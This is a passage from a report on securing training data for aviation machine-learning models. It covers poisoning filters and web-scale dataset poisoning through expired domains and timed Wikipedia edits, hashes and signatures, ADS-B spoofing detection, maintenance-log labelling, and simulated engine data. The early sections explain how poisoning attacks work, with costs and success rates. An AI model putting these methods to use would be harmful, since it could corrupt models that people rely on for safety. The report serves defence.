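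Baracaldo and colleagues simplified the task by assuming that compromised devices sent only poisoned data and uncompromised ones only clean data. They also considered only attacks that lower overall accuracy. A backdoor barely affects accuracy on ordinary examples, so the filter would be unlikely to remove the group that contained it. Successful attacks can also be much smaller than the ones they tested. A 2023 experiment with web images, described below, poisoned 0.00025% of the data, compared with 10% or more in this study. Stokes and colleagues also point out that the IBM method doesn't use hashes to verify the data itself and relies on a separate system to protect the provenance information from tampering.

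Rare failures would cause a further problem in aviation. Suppose only one station has recorded a particular valve fault, and the trusted set contains no example of it. Learning about this fault can't improve the model's accuracy on the trusted set and may reduce it, so the filter may remove that station's data. Engineers could use the method to choose which sources to inspect, but they shouldn't let it delete data automatically.

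### Trusted addresses with changed content

Many allowlists identify sources by location, such as a web address or a supplier's server. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how this approach can fail. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, publishers of many large image datasets distribute only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately.

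Domain names expire if their owners stop paying for them, and then anybody can buy them. The new owner can put any image at an address that is still on a dataset's list, but cannot change the captions. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million images, for $60. Even a new list can have this problem. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release about 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

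The researchers bought some of these domains and logged the requests without supplying any images. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They found no evidence that anyone else had used this attack. The only suspicious domain in one smaller dataset belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

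Hashes solve this particular problem. The dataset's publishers record a hash of every image when they first collect it, and the download program discards any image that no longer matches. The publishers of six datasets added such hashes after the researchers contacted them. Hashes only help, however, if the download program checks them and they cover the image itself. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but most of the popular download programs didn't check them. LAION-5B came with hashes of the web addresses and captions, which can't be used to detect a changed image.

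Checking images against their original hashes can discard much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of 3.3 million images with what was at the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of them probably because a website had resized or recompressed them. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but attackers can design poisoned images to get past them.

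Hash checks should rarely reject a legitimate raw flight recording, because there is seldom a good reason to change one. Processed data may change more often, since a supplier may decode old flights again with better software. The resulting hash mismatch is useful because it prompts the developers to ask for a new signed version. The allowlist should therefore specify the acceptable keys and hashes as well as the server that provides the files.

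Attackers can also poison datasets built from scheduled copies of a changing source. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so a vandal can edit a page just before the copying program reaches it. Editors may undo the change within minutes, but it remains in the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that attackers could get false text into 6.5% of English articles this way, although Wikipedia's limits on editing would probably reduce that.

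If an airline exports its maintenance log for retraining on the first of every month, somebody could enter a false fault the evening before and delete it the next morning, after the export. The false fault would remain in the training set even though it was gone from the log. Carlini and colleagues recommend holding each copy back for a while and applying trusted corrections before releasing it, and an airline could do the same.

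### What security agencies recommend

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *AI Data Security*, joint guidance on protecting training data that includes many of the measures described above. It recommends that organisations sign the original data and that anyone who changes the data sign the new version. Organisations should store the data in a signed database that only allows additions, so that a permanently altered example becomes a new entry. They should check the database's certificate at the start of every training run and, if the check fails, stop training and audit the whole database.

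The agencies concede that organisations may have to delete old data even from such a database. Organisations could keep the hashes and lineage records after deleting the files, so that they can still trace models trained on those files.

Their advice on telling poisoning from natural change is less convincing. They suggest that slow changes in a model's performance usually mean the incoming data has drifted, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attack. An attacker who knows this can poison the data slowly. Engines also wear gradually, so an airline would expect slow changes and might not look into them.

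In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published separate advice on the AI supply chain that follows up on the 2025 guidance but does not replace it. Agencies from seven other countries joined a revised edition in March 2026. The New Zealand version, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems until it passes tests. It also recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists an AI system's components. According to SamSearch's *CISA and G7 Issue New Guidance on AI Software Bill of Materials*, US and other G7 agencies issued voluntary minimum requirements for such lists in May 2026.

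The 2026 edition, like IBM's researchers, suggests training models on different parts of the data and comparing them, but warns that this may be too expensive where the risk is low. It also cites the 2025 joint guidance on data security as confirmation that attackers are already poisoning training data. That guidance explains how such attacks work but doesn't identify any incidents. Both documents are general advice and set no requirements for aircraft or spacecraft.

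### What signatures cannot prevent

Someone who steals the dataset team's secret key can sign altered labels that will pass every check. Once the team notices the theft, it can declare the key invalid, or revoke it. C2PA uses trusted timestamps so that a revocation can apply only to signatures from a certain period, leaving older records valid. The team still has to work out when the theft happened. It will keep some forged records if it picks too late a date and throw away good flight records if it picks one too early.

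An insider with signing rights can sign false labels without stealing a key. The airline can require a second person to approve each batch of labels, so that a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. The signature will at least identify who approved a false label, which may discourage some people and helps an investigation.

Approved software can also alter data. Suppose the decoding program for the A320 recordings has an error that makes every pressure reading two per cent too high. The program's hash matches its manifest because the airline approved this version, and the signatures on its output are valid. Decoding a sample of flights with a second, independently written program might reveal the error, unless both programs use the same faulty layout document. After somebody finds the error, the lineage records show which flights and models it affected.

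Finally, the content may have been false before anyone signed it. According to the 2026 guidance, hashes and signatures don't cover changes made before publication. They also don't correct data that was wrong when it was recorded, such as a date a mechanic entered by mistake or a false radio signal that a recorder stored accurately.

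## Aircraft position broadcasts: true recordings of false signals

Most airliners broadcast their position about twice a second through a system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). The aircraft calculates its position from satellite navigation signals, such as GPS, and transmits it with its altitude, speed and identity. Air traffic controllers and nearby aircraft use these messages, but anyone can pick them up with a cheap receiver or send them with a suitable transmitter. Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025) point out in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* that the system has no way to authenticate the sender or the data. Each message includes a cyclic redundancy check, but a forger can calculate a valid one.

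Volunteers in many countries run receivers and share the broadcasts they record online. The OpenSky Network collects these recordings for research. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (Park, Lee and Son, 2026) uses 607 million OpenSky reports from 8,015 aircraft, covering only three months over Northeast Asia.

Several research groups have trained models on ADS-B recordings. Habler and Shabtai, whose work Ngamboé and colleagues review, trained one on complete flights to learn normal message sequences and flag abnormal ones. Olive and colleagues built another to find unusual situations in traffic flow. Other researchers use the broadcasts as ground truth. *Stone Soup* (2025), a study of software that tracks several aircraft at once, does this with the positions of aircraft over Great Britain.

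### Invented aircraft and misplaced aircraft

Such a dataset can contain a wrong position because someone used affordable, widely available radio equipment to transmit messages for an aircraft that doesn't exist. It can also contain one because a real aircraft's satellite navigation receiver calculated the wrong position, even though its ADS-B transmitter was working properly.

Interference with satellite navigation causes the latter fault. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position or becomes less accurate. Spoofing imitates them, so the receiver calculates the wrong position. Satellite navigation is vulnerable to both because its signals are extremely weak and lack authentication, according to EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025).

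A spoofing transmitter at Rostov, in southern Russia, affected 293 flights between November 2024 and February 2025. These flights broadcast more than 21,000 false positions in a circle around Rostov, according to ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025).

If a volunteer on the source allowlist recorded and signed one of these flights, the signature and every later hash would be valid, because the receiver stored exactly what the aircraft transmitted. Signing the messages on board would make it harder to invent aircraft, but a spoofed aircraft would still broadcast its false position with a valid signature.

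### How much of the data is affected

Six countries around the Baltic told ICAO that interference affected about 7.5% of flights in their airspace in May 2024 and 27.4% in April 2025. The April figure amounted to 41,282 flights, and the share was above 42% in some regions. The six countries blame Russia, and the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, concluded that the source was on Russian territory.

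The global trend is less steep. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, collects flight data from more than 300 operators. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 39.9 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025, although late reports may still raise the 2025 figure. IATA does not yet have a comparable measure of spoofing.

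It is hard for a dataset team to avoid the problem by excluding the affected regions, because there are many of them and they change. In 2026, EASA listed 43 regions of airspace as the main ones affected over seven days and 49 over 30 days, including Helsinki, Yangon and Mogadishu. IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports a significant increase in interference in Latin America and the Caribbean since September 2025.

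The effects also persist after an aircraft leaves the region. IATA found that satellite receivers often need more than 30 minutes to recover, and an airliner flies about 450 kilometres in 30 minutes. Workshop slides from ICAO (2026) describe 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74% of them reported good position quality again after leaving the area, but about 10% still reported the worst possible quality when they reached oceanic airspace on the other side of Europe.

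### Quality indicators

ADS-B messages include estimates from the aircraft's navigation receiver of how reliable its position is. The Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) runs from 0, for an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles, to 11, for a position within 7.5 metres. EASA treats 7, which corresponds to about 370 metres, as the boundary between good and bad values. It suspects jamming only if several aircraft in the same area report bad values and each reported good values for long enough earlier in the flight. This prevents faulty equipment on one aircraft from being mistaken for an attack.

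The quality indicators are much less useful against spoofing. A receiver calculates them from the same signals as the position, so a consistent set of counterfeit signals can produce good indicator values. Park and colleagues examined 34 days for which an official notice had warned pilots of unreliable GPS in South Korean airspace. They confirmed 3,065 positions that were inconsistent with the aircraft's track, and more than 99% of these had indicators that met the US minimum for ADS-B. Their method looks for sudden jumps, so the sample excludes jamming that makes a position less certain without moving it. The indicators may still work well for that kind of jamming.

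This finding means the spoofing figures above from the Baltic countries and EASA are probably too low, because both rely largely on the quality indicators in ADS-B messages. Someone who invents an aircraft can set its indicators to any value.

### Speed and altitude

Software can also test whether the movement is physically possible. If the reported position moves ten kilometres in five seconds, the aircraft would have to be flying at 2,000 metres per second, about eight times the speed of an airliner.

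Errors in a receiver's clock can produce the same symptom. An airliner at 250 metres per second covers 250 metres between two reports that are one second apart. If the clock error makes the gap look like 0.3 seconds, the apparent speed is 833 metres per second, although both positions are correct. Clock errors are common in volunteer networks, so Park and colleagues check every suspicious report in several steps:

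1. They select reports with an apparent speed above 650 metres per second.
2. They draw a smooth curve through up to 100 neighbouring reports from the same aircraft, leaving out the suspicious one, and measure how far it lies from the curve. The scatter of the neighbours determines how much distance is acceptable.
3. They measure the distance from the report just before it, which must also be unusually large.
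4. They look for groups of confirmed reports from at least two aircraft, within 35 kilometres and 75 minutes of each other. Busy airspace requires larger groups.

During the 34 days, 54,309 reports exceeded the speed limit, but the two distance tests confirmed only 3,065 of them as false. Deleting every report above the limit would therefore have removed about 17 apparently sound reports for each confirmed false one.

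The last step produced 250 groups during the warning period, none in the four weeks before it and 19 in the four weeks after. An earlier method without the distance tests found 47, 56 and 30 in the same three periods, so the new method fits the dates of the warning better. But the warning did not specify which aircraft had problems or when, so the study can't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

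Speed tests are also better at finding the start and end of a spoofing event than its middle. At Rostov, each affected flight broadcast an average of about 72 false positions. The jumps into and out of the circle may look impossible, but the positions on the circle can form a smooth track. Park and colleagues confirmed an average of only 2.5 false positions per affected aircraft, which would fit this pattern. A dataset team should therefore examine all the positions between two jumps as well as the jumps.

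Altitude provides a partly independent check because aircraft measure air pressure without satellites. Many also broadcast the difference between their pressure altitude and their satellite altitude. If that difference suddenly changes by thousands of metres, the satellite position is probably wrong.

### Comparing receivers

An aircraft at 10,000 metres is above the radio horizon of receivers up to about 400 kilometres away. If eight working receivers should pick up its broadcasts and only one reports them, someone may have faked the signal with a weak transmitter near that receiver, or the receiver's owner may have made up the data. Hills and busy radio channels also cause gaps, so a single missing report is only weak evidence of a false signal.

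All eight receivers will record the same false position for a spoofed airliner, so agreement between them doesn't help detect the spoofing. The exact times at which they receive the message are more informative, because they depend on the transmitter's real location. Radio waves travel about 300 metres per microsecond (µs, a millionth of a second).

Suppose receiver B is 153 kilometres east of receiver A, and receiver C is 126 kilometres north of A. An aircraft reports that it is 105 kilometres east and 36 kilometres north of A. The example leaves out altitude and measures each arrival time from the earliest one.

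| Receiver | Distance from reported position | Expected arrival | Measured arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 111 km | 170 µs | 0 µs |
| B | 60 km | 0 µs | 170 µs |
| C | 138 km | 261 µs | 140 µs |

The measured times contradict the report. They also give the transmitter's real position. The delay of 170 µs at B means that the transmitter is 51 kilometres farther from B than from A, and the delay of 140 µs at C means that it is 42 kilometres farther from C than from A. If the transmitter is x kilometres east and y kilometres north of A, at a distance r, then

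x² + y² = r²

(x − 153)² + y² = (r + 51)²

x² + (y − 126)² = (r + 42)²

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives x = 68 − r/3 and y = 56 − r/3. Putting these into the first equation gives 7r² + 744r − 69,840 = 0, and the only positive solution is r = 60. The transmitter is therefore 48 kilometres east and 36 kilometres north of A, and the reported position is 57 kilometres too far east.

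This method, multilateration, can expose both faults. If the calculated position moves like an airliner, the aircraft is probably real and has a navigation problem. If it stays in one place on the ground, somebody is probably transmitting signals for an aircraft that doesn't exist. For a real aircraft, the method also recovers a correct position, which the dataset team can store next to the false one.

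Multilateration needs at least three receivers to pick up the same message, or four if the altitude is unknown, so it doesn't work over most oceans. It also needs accurate clocks, since an error of one microsecond changes a distance by 300 metres. Some receivers take their time from GPS, and EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) warns that jamming and spoofing can disrupt ground systems that rely on GPS time. The same interference could therefore corrupt both the broadcast positions and the multilateration used to check them.

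Researchers can reduce this risk with measurements from outside aviation. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026) looks for interference in the background noise that a group of NASA satellites records. For a US test range, it compares the results with announced jamming tests, and counts a test as active only when at least four aircraft report poor quality at once.

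### A detector trained on OpenSky data

Ngamboé and colleagues trained a neural network to detect forged messages that change an aircraft's data gradually. Using OpenSky recordings from three days, they first trained it to predict the next message in one day's ordinary traffic. They then altered some flights in the other two days' recordings, adding 82 feet of altitude, 1.9 knots of speed or one degree of heading with every message, and trained and tested the network on those recordings.

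These changes would be hard to detect with simple plausibility tests. The recordings have one entry every ten seconds, so 82 feet per message looks like a climb of about 490 feet per minute, which is gentle for an airliner. After 50 messages, the altitude is wrong by 4,100 feet.

The best version detected 99.0% of the altered examples and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the others. The training data did not include an attack that makes the aircraft appear to stand still. When the researchers tested the network on this attack, detection fell to 91.2% and false alarms rose to 3.6%.

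Even the better false-alarm rate could be a problem in practice, because attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 sequences were forged, the detector would find 99 of them but also raise about 1,200 false alarms, so only one alarm in 13 would be real.

The researchers also treated the original recordings as genuine and described no screening for interference. If some of the flights had already encountered spoofing, the network would have learned to treat their false positions as normal. The published scores would not reveal this, because the test data came from the same source and was labeled the same way.

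An older detector analyses the radio signal itself. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the detector caught 99.34% of forged messages from ground transmitters, with 0.43% false alarms, though the attack data came from a shielded test chamber. The detector is unlikely to flag a real aircraft with a navigation problem, because the aircraft's radio signal is genuine. It also can't check datasets that contain only decoded positions.

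### Delete, flag or keep?

EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future. A model that uses ADS-B data will therefore receive false positions in service, however its developers handle those in the training set.

Deleting false positions makes sense if the model should learn only how aircraft really move, but the deletion should remove as little else as possible. In the South Korean warning period, confirmed false positions made up about 0.0014% of all messages, but 1,228 of the 6,402 aircraft (19%) had broadcast at least one. Deleting all data from those aircraft would discard far more good data than bad. Deleting all data from the worst-affected regions would leave the model with no examples of ordinary traffic there. Any automatic deletion may also remove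 genuine emergencies that look like errors.

Flagging is the best default because the team can undo it, or revise the flags when a better check becomes available. The team leaves the original messages unchanged, so their hashes still match, and stores the flags in a separate signed file. Each flag should include the start and end of the suspected interference, the check that found it and, if possible, the aircraft's real position.

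Developers need the contaminated flights as examples when they build interference detectors or tracking software that has to keep working during interference. They should use the false positions as model input, never as the correct answer. For tracking software, the correct answer should come from multilateration, radar or another source that doesn't depend on satellite navigation.

Reliable labels for these examples are hard to get. Pilot reports are incomplete, partly because EASA allows airlines not to report jamming that had no effect on safety. If the labels come from a speed test, the model may learn to recognise jumps and miss slow drifts. EASA recommends that airlines search their own flight recordings for interference, which could provide better labels. EASA and EUROCONTROL say international working groups are also developing a way for aircraft to include their receiver's interference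 status in ADS-B messages. This will help only when the receiver detects the interference.

Developers should not split an interference event between the training and test sets, just as they should not split the flights before one valve failure. On 5 January 2026, Park and colleagues found false positions from six of 14 aircraft that crossed an area south of Seoul. The data from all six should go into the same set.

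Developers should report results for clean and contaminated flights separately. If 1% of the flights in a test set have interference, a model that fails on all of them can still score 99%. At the April 2025 rate of interference, the same model would fail on more than a quarter of flights in the Baltic region.

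## Flight and maintenance records: rare failures and forged paperwork

To train a model to predict breakdowns, developers need to match flight recordings with maintenance logs to find which flights came shortly before a breakdown. Yang and Desell (2022), in *A Large-Scale Annotated Multivariate Time Series Aviation Maintenance Dataset from the NGAFID*, did this for a public dataset. They used the National General Aviation Flight Information Database (NGAFID), a US collection of recordings from private and training flights, and linked 28,935 of its more than 780,000 flights to 2,111 unplanned repairs. The linked flights were all by Cessna 172s from one flight school. Every second, 23 sensors recorded data on the engine, the electrical system and the aircraft's movement, for 31,177 hours in total.

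### From a mechanic's note to a label

The labels start as short notes in a logbook. In *MaintNet*, Akhbardeh, Desell and Zampieri (2020) published 6,169 of these notes from the University of North Dakota's aviation programme. Each gives the date, the problem and what the mechanic did about it. Mechanics abbreviate and misspell, so "baffle", a plate that guides cooling air around the engine, also appears as BAFL, BAFLE and BAF. The researchers replaced each unknown word with the word in a specialist dictionary that they could reach by adding, removing or changing the fewest letters. BAFLE, for example, is one letter away from BAFFLE. In a sample of the logs, this method succeeded in 97% of cases, compared with 59% for the best ordinary spellchecker.

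The word closest in spelling can still be the wrong correction. One note abbreviates "gasket" as GSK, which is three single-letter changes from GASKET but only two from GAS. MaintNet therefore includes an expert-checked list of abbreviations. A tool that reduces words to their basic form also turned "left", as in the left engine, into "leave" until the researchers added exceptions.

Software then grouped notes with similar wording, and experts validated the groups. Yang and Desell used 36 of these groups as fault types. Some notes fit more than one group. In one published note, a mechanic secured a loose baffle seal with a new rivet, and there are separate groups for baffle seals and baffle rivets. *LogSyn* (2025) describes a different scheme, in which a language model sorted general aviation logs into eight categories. One category covers both leaking rocker cover gaskets and leaking intake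 manifolds. Switching schemes changes the labels even if nobody edits the logs, so the lineage record should include the version of the grouping software, or the language model and its instructions.

To link the notes to flights in an earlier version of the dataset, Yang, LaBella and Desell (2021), in *Predictive Maintenance for General Aviation Using Convolutional Transformers*, used the aircraft's registration to find the five flights before and after each repair. They kept those within two days of the repair and labelled flights before it as faulty and flights after it as healthy. The log gives the day of a repair but not the time, so they dropped all flights on that day. The 2022 version includes 6,504 flights from maintenance periods, but the smaller benchmark set that Yang and Desell used to compare models leaves them out.

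### Weak links in the NGAFID labels

These labels are based on dates, and nobody confirmed the part's condition on each flight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a repair may not have fixed the problem, or that the pilot may have reported a fault that wasn't there. A failed repair would mean that the flights after it were wrongly labeled healthy, and a mistaken report would mean that the flights before the repair were wrongly labeled faulty.

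The choice of healthy flights is also a problem. In the airliner dataset described earlier, Lin and colleagues excluded the 50 flights after each fault because a newly repaired system may behave unusually. But in the NGAFID benchmark, all the healthy examples come from the two days after a repair. A model could learn to recognise signs of recent maintenance, such as a test flight or fresh oil, and still score well. It might then raise false alarms on healthy aircraft that haven't been in the workshop for months.

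Some of the published counts are hard to reconcile. Five flights before each of 2,111 repairs would be at most 10,555 flights, but subtracting the other flights from the total leaves 12,140. Yang and Desell also mention 9,085 cases of leaking intake gaskets, which is more than all the notes in MaintNet's aviation logbook. These may be misprints, or the counts may cover different things. A lineage record with an entry for each repair would show which explanation is right.

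Outsiders can't investigate this because, for privacy, the public release leaves out aircraft registrations, dates, positions and the text of the logs. Replacing each registration with a random code and each date with a day number would hide some of this while still letting researchers link related flights. It wouldn't guarantee anonymity, since someone could match the flight pattern with other records.

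User feedback could introduce new errors. In 2021, the researchers added their best models to NGAFID's website, where users can rate a prediction as accurate, inaccurate or unsure. They planned to use these ratings to improve the models and expand the dataset. A user who sees the prediction first may simply agree with it, and someone with an account could deliberately submit false ratings. The ratings should be stored separately from mechanics' findings, each with the user's name and the model version.

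### What the models learned

The benchmark contains 5,602 flights before repairs and 5,844 after them, covering 19 types of fault. Yang and Desell tested three models on two tasks. The table shows each model's best result and the score for always answering "healthy".

| Model | Faulty or healthy? | Which fault, if any? |
|---|---|---|
| Always "healthy" | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| MiniRocket | 59.8% | 50.4% |
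| InceptionTime | 75.5% | 55.4% |
| ConvMHSA | 76.1% | 56.3% |

The two neural networks, InceptionTime and ConvMHSA, learned something about whether a flight came before or after a repair, but little about the type of fault. More than 95% of the time, models trained to identify the fault type predicted "healthy" or one of the two most common faults, leaking intake gaskets and loose or leaking rocker covers. These two faults account for 6,401 of the 12,140 flights before repairs in the full dataset, while spark plug faults account for 15.

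Yang and Desell also checked whether InceptionTime detected intake gasket faults better just before the repair than a few flights earlier. They found no statistically significant difference, and concluded that the model could predict the need for maintenance in advance. But a worsening leak should become easier to detect, so the lack of improvement could also mean that the model recognised something else about these flights.

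Preparing the recordings may also have removed useful evidence. The researchers kept only the last 4,096 seconds (about 68 minutes) of each flight. A 90-minute recording would lose its first 22 minutes, which normally include the ignition check that pilots make before take-off. That check could be the best chance to detect a bad spark plug.

How researchers split the data also matters. In 2021, the researchers tested their models only on aircraft absent from the training set. Given one flight before an intake gasket repair and one after it, the best model gave the earlier flight a higher fault score about 83% of the time. Users of the public 2022 release can't set up this test because they don't know which flights belong to the same aircraft. *LiteInception* reports 81.9% accuracy at detecting faults in NGAFID data, but it used a different split from Yang and Desell, so it is unclear how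 much of the improvement comes from the model.

### Engines that fail in a simulator

Because real failures are scarce, NASA's Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation (C-MAPSS) simulates them in a large turbofan engine, the type that powers airliners. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) explains that each simulated engine starts out working normally, then develops a fault that grows exponentially, with randomly chosen parameters. The best-known C-MAPSS data contains about 700 training engines that run until they fail and about 700 test engines whose records stop before failure. A model trained on this data has to predict an engine's remaining useful life, meaning how many more flights it can make.

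The original data has only one set of measurements per flight. A newer version, N-CMAPSS, feeds recordings of real flights into the simulator and stores measurements from the whole flight. The engines' wear is still computed. Cheng and Miao (2026), in *CruiseBench*, give the equation for the damage after t flights of abnormal wear, leaving out noise and the starting offset:

D(t) = exp(a × t^b) − 1

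Here a is between 0.001 and 0.003, and b is between 1.4 and 1.6. If a is 0.002 and b is 1.5, the damage is 0.07 after 10 flights, 0.20 after 20 and 0.66 after 40. Raising b to 1.6 increases the damage after 40 flights by 64%, to 1.08. Someone could make this change to every engine without leaving the permitted range, so a range check wouldn't detect it. The lineage record for simulated data should include the equation's parameters, the software version, the input flights and the random seed.

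| | NGAFID | N-CMAPSS |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | Real | Simulated from real flight profiles |
| Failures | 2,111 unplanned repairs | 90 engines, all of which fail |
| Source of the label | Date in a maintenance log | Simulator |
| Main doubt | Was the part really faulty before the repair and sound after it? | Do real engines wear like the simulated ones? |

*Fault Prognosis of Turbofan Engines* (2023) reports that the engines in N-CMAPSS typically last between 60 and 100 flights. A real airliner engine usually makes thousands between overhauls. Compressing an engine's life makes it practical to simulate many failures and compare prediction methods on them, but it doesn't show how well a model would predict failures from a kind of wear that nobody programmed into the simulation. Researchers have measured more directly how much performance drops between simulated and real images of spacecraft,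 as a later section describes.

Even when a simulator provides exact labels, researchers may alter them. Many cap the labeled number of flights remaining because an engine shows little wear early in its life. In one N-CMAPSS subset, Cheng and Miao label every engine with more than 38 flights left as having 38. They chose this cap by assuming that a model can detect damage once it reaches 5% of its final value. Assuming 10% would lower the cap to 34, and using no threshold would raise it to 46. Changing the cap changes the labels, which can change a model's average error.

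Cheng and Miao compared 15 N-CMAPSS studies and concluded that the results should not be ranked together. Eight studies used only one subset, which contains nine engines. Some kept every measurement, while another kept one in a thousand. Others gave their models the simulator's health parameters, which directly represent engine wear but which no sensor on a real engine measures. Cheng and Miao's benchmark fixes these choices and uses only the cruise part of each flight. It stores the start and end of each cruise segment in a separate file and leaves the original data unchanged, so the selection is easy to check.

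Descriptions of the data can also become less accurate as researchers reuse it. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft engines, calls its C-MAPSS data "empirical", although it comes from a simulator of commercial engines. It also reports 249 training engines and 248 test engines in one subset, while *Deep Learning-Based Residual Useful Lifetime Prediction for Assets with Uncertain Failure Modes* (2024) reverses the two numbers. The difference is trivial for training, but a signed manifest would have prevented both mistakes. A manifest with file hashes could also have helped Cheng and Miao, who had to leave out one N-CMAPSS file because they couldn't open it, by showing whether the file was damaged before or after publication.

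### How many flights does a rare event need?

Real datasets are small compared with the rarity of the failures that matter most. Suppose an event occurs once in 100,000 flights and a dataset has 30,000 flights. The expected number of examples is 30,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.3. The probability that the event is absent from one flight is 0.99999, so the probability that it is absent from all of them is

0.99999^30,000 ≈ 0.74

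The dataset will probably contain no example at all. Its developers can't conclude from this that the event never happens. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, they can look for the rate p at which 30,000 flights without the event would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^30,000 = 0.05

The solution is about 3/30,000, or one in 10,000 flights. This 95% upper bound is ten times the true rate in this example. Dividing 3 by the number of flights is a shortcut known as the rule of three.

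| Flights | Expected examples | Chance of none | Upper bound if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 74% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 1 in 333,000 |

The calculation assumes that the flights are independent and represent the conditions of use. The NGAFID dataset has almost 30,000 flights, but the researchers selected them because they were close to a repair, so they can't show how often faults occur in ordinary flying. They also can't provide an upper bound for another type of aircraft.

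Several flights before the same breakdown are not independent examples either. The 15 spark plug flights could come from as few as three repairs, since the dataset includes up to five flights before each. A model with a true detection rate of 37% would have a 5% chance of detecting all three faults in a test, because 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. Detecting all three therefore doesn't rule out that a model misses more than half of these faults.

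### When a poisoning filter removes the failures

Filters that delete outliers can delete rare failures along with poisoned records. In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 records, 10 are poisoned and 50 show genuine rare events. A filter flags 1,000 records, of which 8 are poisoned, 40 show rare events and 952 are ordinary.

| | Original dataset | After deleting all flagged records | After a perfect review |
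|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 100,000 | 99,000 | 99,992 |
| Poisoned | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Genuine rare events | 50 | 10 | 50 |

Automatic deletion removes 80% of the poisoned records and 80% of the rare events. The developers lose five rare events for every poisoned record they remove. They may not notice the loss, because missing 10 rare events in a test set of 20,000 records would lower accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

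The filter is still useful for deciding what to review. A random selection of 1,000 records would contain a poisoned one only about once in ten tries, while the filter's selection contains eight. At ten minutes per record, the review would take about 167 hours, roughly a month of work for one person. Reviewers will also make mistakes, and they won't see the two poisoned records that the filter missed. Two records in 100,000 is eight times the share that Carlini and colleagues poisoned in their experiment with web images, although their result may not apply to flight data.

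Experiments with fault detectors suggest that the conflict is real, although they didn't test poisoning filters. Yang and colleagues trained a network to reproduce healthy NGAFID flights, expecting it to do worse on faulty ones, but its errors were about the same for both. Yang and Desell explain that the pilot's actions and the weather affect the readings more than most faults do. In their example, a barrel roll would hide any effect of a leaking gasket.

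Lin and colleagues found a similar problem with airliners. For the A320 sensing-line fault, only 18% of the alarms from the best detector trained only on normal flights were correct, compared with 100% for the best classifier trained on labelled faults. A poisoning filter trained only on normal flights could likewise flag many unusual but clean flight records and miss poisoned ones that look ordinary.

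To judge a flagged record, a reviewer needs the lineage record to provide:

- the raw recording and its hash, so that the reviewer can decode it again with the correct layout
- the aircraft's previous and following flights, to see whether the strange reading developed gradually or appears only once
- the original maintenance note, including who wrote it and when, and any later corrections
- the rule or software version that turned the note into a label
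- the other records from the same mechanic, upload or simulator run, since poisoned records may share a source
- any independent evidence, such as a workshop's inspection of the removed part

Suppose a recording shows oil pressure falling to zero for three seconds. If the workshop found a broken oil pump, the reviewer should keep the record even if it is the only one of its kind. If the raw file shows normal pressure, something went wrong during processing, and the reviewer should check every file from the same processing run. If the evidence doesn't show whether the drop was real, the developers can leave the record out of training without deleting it. They should document each decision and require a second reviewer before removing an example of a rare fault.

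### Forged certificates for engine parts

Independent evidence matters because maintenance paperwork can be false. From January 2019 to July 2023, the British company AOG Technics sold more than 60,000 aircraft engine parts with forged release certificates, the documents that guarantee a part's airworthiness. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used airliner engine. According to the UK Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, the company's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on his home computer. He also forged shipping documents so the parts appeared to come directly from manufacturers, and invented employees to sign emails and paperwork.

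Many of the parts were real but second-hand. Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* reports that the company sold thousands of used parts with false information about their origin and condition. The 60,000 parts were worth £6.9 million, about £115 each on average, so most were probably small.

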